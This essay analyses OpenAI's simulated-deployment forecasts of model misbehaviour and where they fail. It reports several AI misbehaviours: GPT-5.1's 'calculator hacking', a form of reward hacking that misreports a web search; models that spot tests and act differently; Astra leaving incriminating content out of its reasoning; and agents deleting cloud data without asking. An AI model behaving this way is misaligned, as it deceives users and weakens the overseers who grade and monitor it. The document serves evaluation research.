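The contrast is partly due to format, because the traditional tests included maths competition problems and tasks that asked for a file called *solution.py*, which are easy to recognise as tests. A model that recognises a maths problem as a test may have no reason to answer it differently. OpenAI also acknowledged that many of its safety tests already use real prompts and don't have this problem. The gap between 5% and 99% therefore overstates the improvement over the tests OpenAI was relying on. It is most relevant to artificial scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception or sabotage, where recognising the test could easily change the result.

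### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model uses its browser tool to do a sum but acts as if it had searched the web. A user who believes ChatGPT searched the web may trust the answer more, although the model looked nothing up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the developer wanted.

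Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking. They concluded that the search would have revealed it before the real release. This is encouraging because the old conversations didn't have to contain the fault for GPT-5.1 to produce it when answering them. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking, it was fairly common, and it was the only new form of misalignment they knew of in the period. One retrospective success doesn't show how often the search would miss something.

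The forecast for GPT-5.4 was the method's worst failure. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was disappearing, when its rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated conditions or chance. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from the conditions. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since replaced. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5 if they had imitated ChatGPT perfectly.

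OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is less reassuring because the simulation of GPT-5.4 almost missed the behaviour. However, the card also reports a check of the improved simulation against GPT-5.5's real traffic. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though several errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

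### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation can only find faults that occur in the sample. If a failure happens independently once in ten million conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in a million is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{10^6}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%$$

Testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a failure that occurred once in ten million messages would have happened about 260 times a day.

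In practice the limit is higher, because one strange reply among a million is easy to overlook. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. To support the claim that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new form of misalignment, Williams and colleagues assumed they would find any fault that appeared at least ten times. They had 700,000 conversations and allowed for up to ten different new faults, so they could rule out only faults more common than about one in 35,000. At the volume of June 2025, a fault just below that rate could occur more than 70,000 times a day.

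Sampling risky conversations more heavily would help. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about medication, once in every 100,000 of them, and these make up 1% of all conversations. A million random conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, while a million conversations about medication would contain ten. The evaluator then multiplies the measured rate by 1% to get the overall rate of one in ten million. This works only if the evaluator knows which conversations are likely to contain the failure. On its alignment blog, OpenAI has announced LASER, which it describes as a way to evaluate safety more efficiently. The tool uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

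A failure can also be rare because the model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt only once in very many attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often this happens using importance sampling, which makes harmful answers more common during the test and then corrects for the increase. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, do something similar by blending a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less safe variant of itself, and needed about a thirtieth as many attempts as ordinary sampling. Neither method finds the unusual prompts that trigger failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), an earlier attempt to predict such failures, cautions that its forecasts can depend heavily on the chosen evaluation set.

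### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so its researchers repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection to see whether outsiders could do something similar. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which would misbehave less often, compared with 50% for guessing.

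The predictions were better than one might expect from WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. The conversations even led GPT-5.1 to commit calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) call the predictions surprisingly accurate, but they report that 95% of them fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore mean anything from about 1 to 110. That is precise enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to decide whether a model has become safer.

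WildChat has few long tasks with tool use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to long tool-use tasks than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for misalignment as a whole, unless a few extreme cases account for most of the 37-fold difference.

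Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0, and the effect was much worse for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model believed. Outsiders would also normally use the API, a disadvantage the experiment didn't test because OpenAI generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved quite differently in the API than in ChatGPT, so an outsider's errors would probably be larger than OpenAI's.

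The public data do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had also been assessed with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings of these models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

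They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The match with Petri is better evidence against favouritism.

### What a replay leaves out

The simulation stops after one reply, so it never shows how the user would respond. This is a serious limitation for problems that build up over a conversation, such as the delusional spirals in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Even when the prefix comes from a long conversation, an older model wrote the earlier replies, so a new model that tends to escalate had no chance to do so in those turns. OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments. However, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as forecast. The missing turns could have caused this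 error, though nobody has shown that they did.

People also change what they ask, and a more capable model may attract different requests, but a simulation of a new model uses questions that people put to the old one. In the GPT-5 series, this mattered less than the faults in the simulated conditions. But misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available. Their results come from a series of fairly similar models and wouldn't necessarily hold if a company added a very different feature, such as a tool that could spend the user's money.

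Testing a model that uses tools is harder still, because a coding agent may make hundreds of requests to files and online services, and an untested model acting on real systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on about 120,000 records of employees' work, a judge saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

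Later simulations were less convincing. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of Astra's difference from it may reflect Astra's own tendency to suspect tests. A reply to a reader's question on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions tool errors and unexpected file changes as triggers for this suspicion, and both seem to occur in real as well as simulated work. Whatever the cause, the main advantage of replaying real conversations is weaker for agents than for chat.

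The Astra simulation covered 54,218 tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The difference was similar after excluding every task in which either model voiced awareness of a test, though this can't remove awareness that a model keeps out of its written reasoning. The grader relies on that reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it. Astra's lower count could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that has become harder to see. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions would usually be visible without the reasoning, so this concern applies more to subtle deception.

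Checking forecasts after release does not reveal the grader's consistent errors, because OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release. If it misses half of all lies both times, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. An accurate forecast shows that the simulation predicts how the grader will label real conversations, but only people or a better grader can establish whether those labels are right.

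OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow it to improve its models with their data. Software first removed account details and identifying information, and the company published only totals. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for their most sensitive questions. These limits protect privacy, but they mean the forecasts may not apply to the conversations the company cannot replay.

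### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI chooses the categories, writes the graders' instructions, stores the conversations and decides whether to release the model. Forecasts would be a useful check on this power, but only if OpenAI published both the forecasts and the outcomes so that anyone could compare them.

OpenAI's forecasts have a mixed record so far. In the GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, OpenAI forecast about 40% more forbidden sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk. The threshold for calling a change significant was loose enough to produce about two false alarms across around 20 categories even if nothing had changed. OpenAI also says in the card that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much, and it promises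 to prioritise such checks.

Two months later, the GPT-6 Astra card reported a simulation of OpenAI employees' work in Codex but no forecast for ChatGPT, and did not compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts with what had happened. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only model whose blind forecasts for ChatGPT the public can compare with real rates. The simulation had a less formal success inside the company. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 when employees used it for coding, and monitoring of their real use found a rise of similar size.

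Outsiders have mostly commented on the results rather than tested the method, and no independent replication appears to exist as of December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay, argues that several of the system card's claims about Astra's alignment go beyond the evidence.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes the closest parallel at another company, a system at the Brazilian bank Nubank. Nubank runs its customer service agents through simulated conversations before customers use them. In these conversations, tools that would change a customer's records return invented responses instead. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses the simulation to discard bad versions but still bases deployment decisions on how real customers fare. It doesn't try to predict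 exact rates, so its experience supports using simulation as a filter but can't confirm OpenAI's forecasts.

An outside auditor could test those forecasts without removing any conversations from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI would give the auditor its predictions and graders before a release, and the auditor would run the graders on real traffic within those systems a few weeks later. The auditor would also need to have people check a sample of the labels, since the same graders would repeat any mistakes they made in OpenAI's own measurement.
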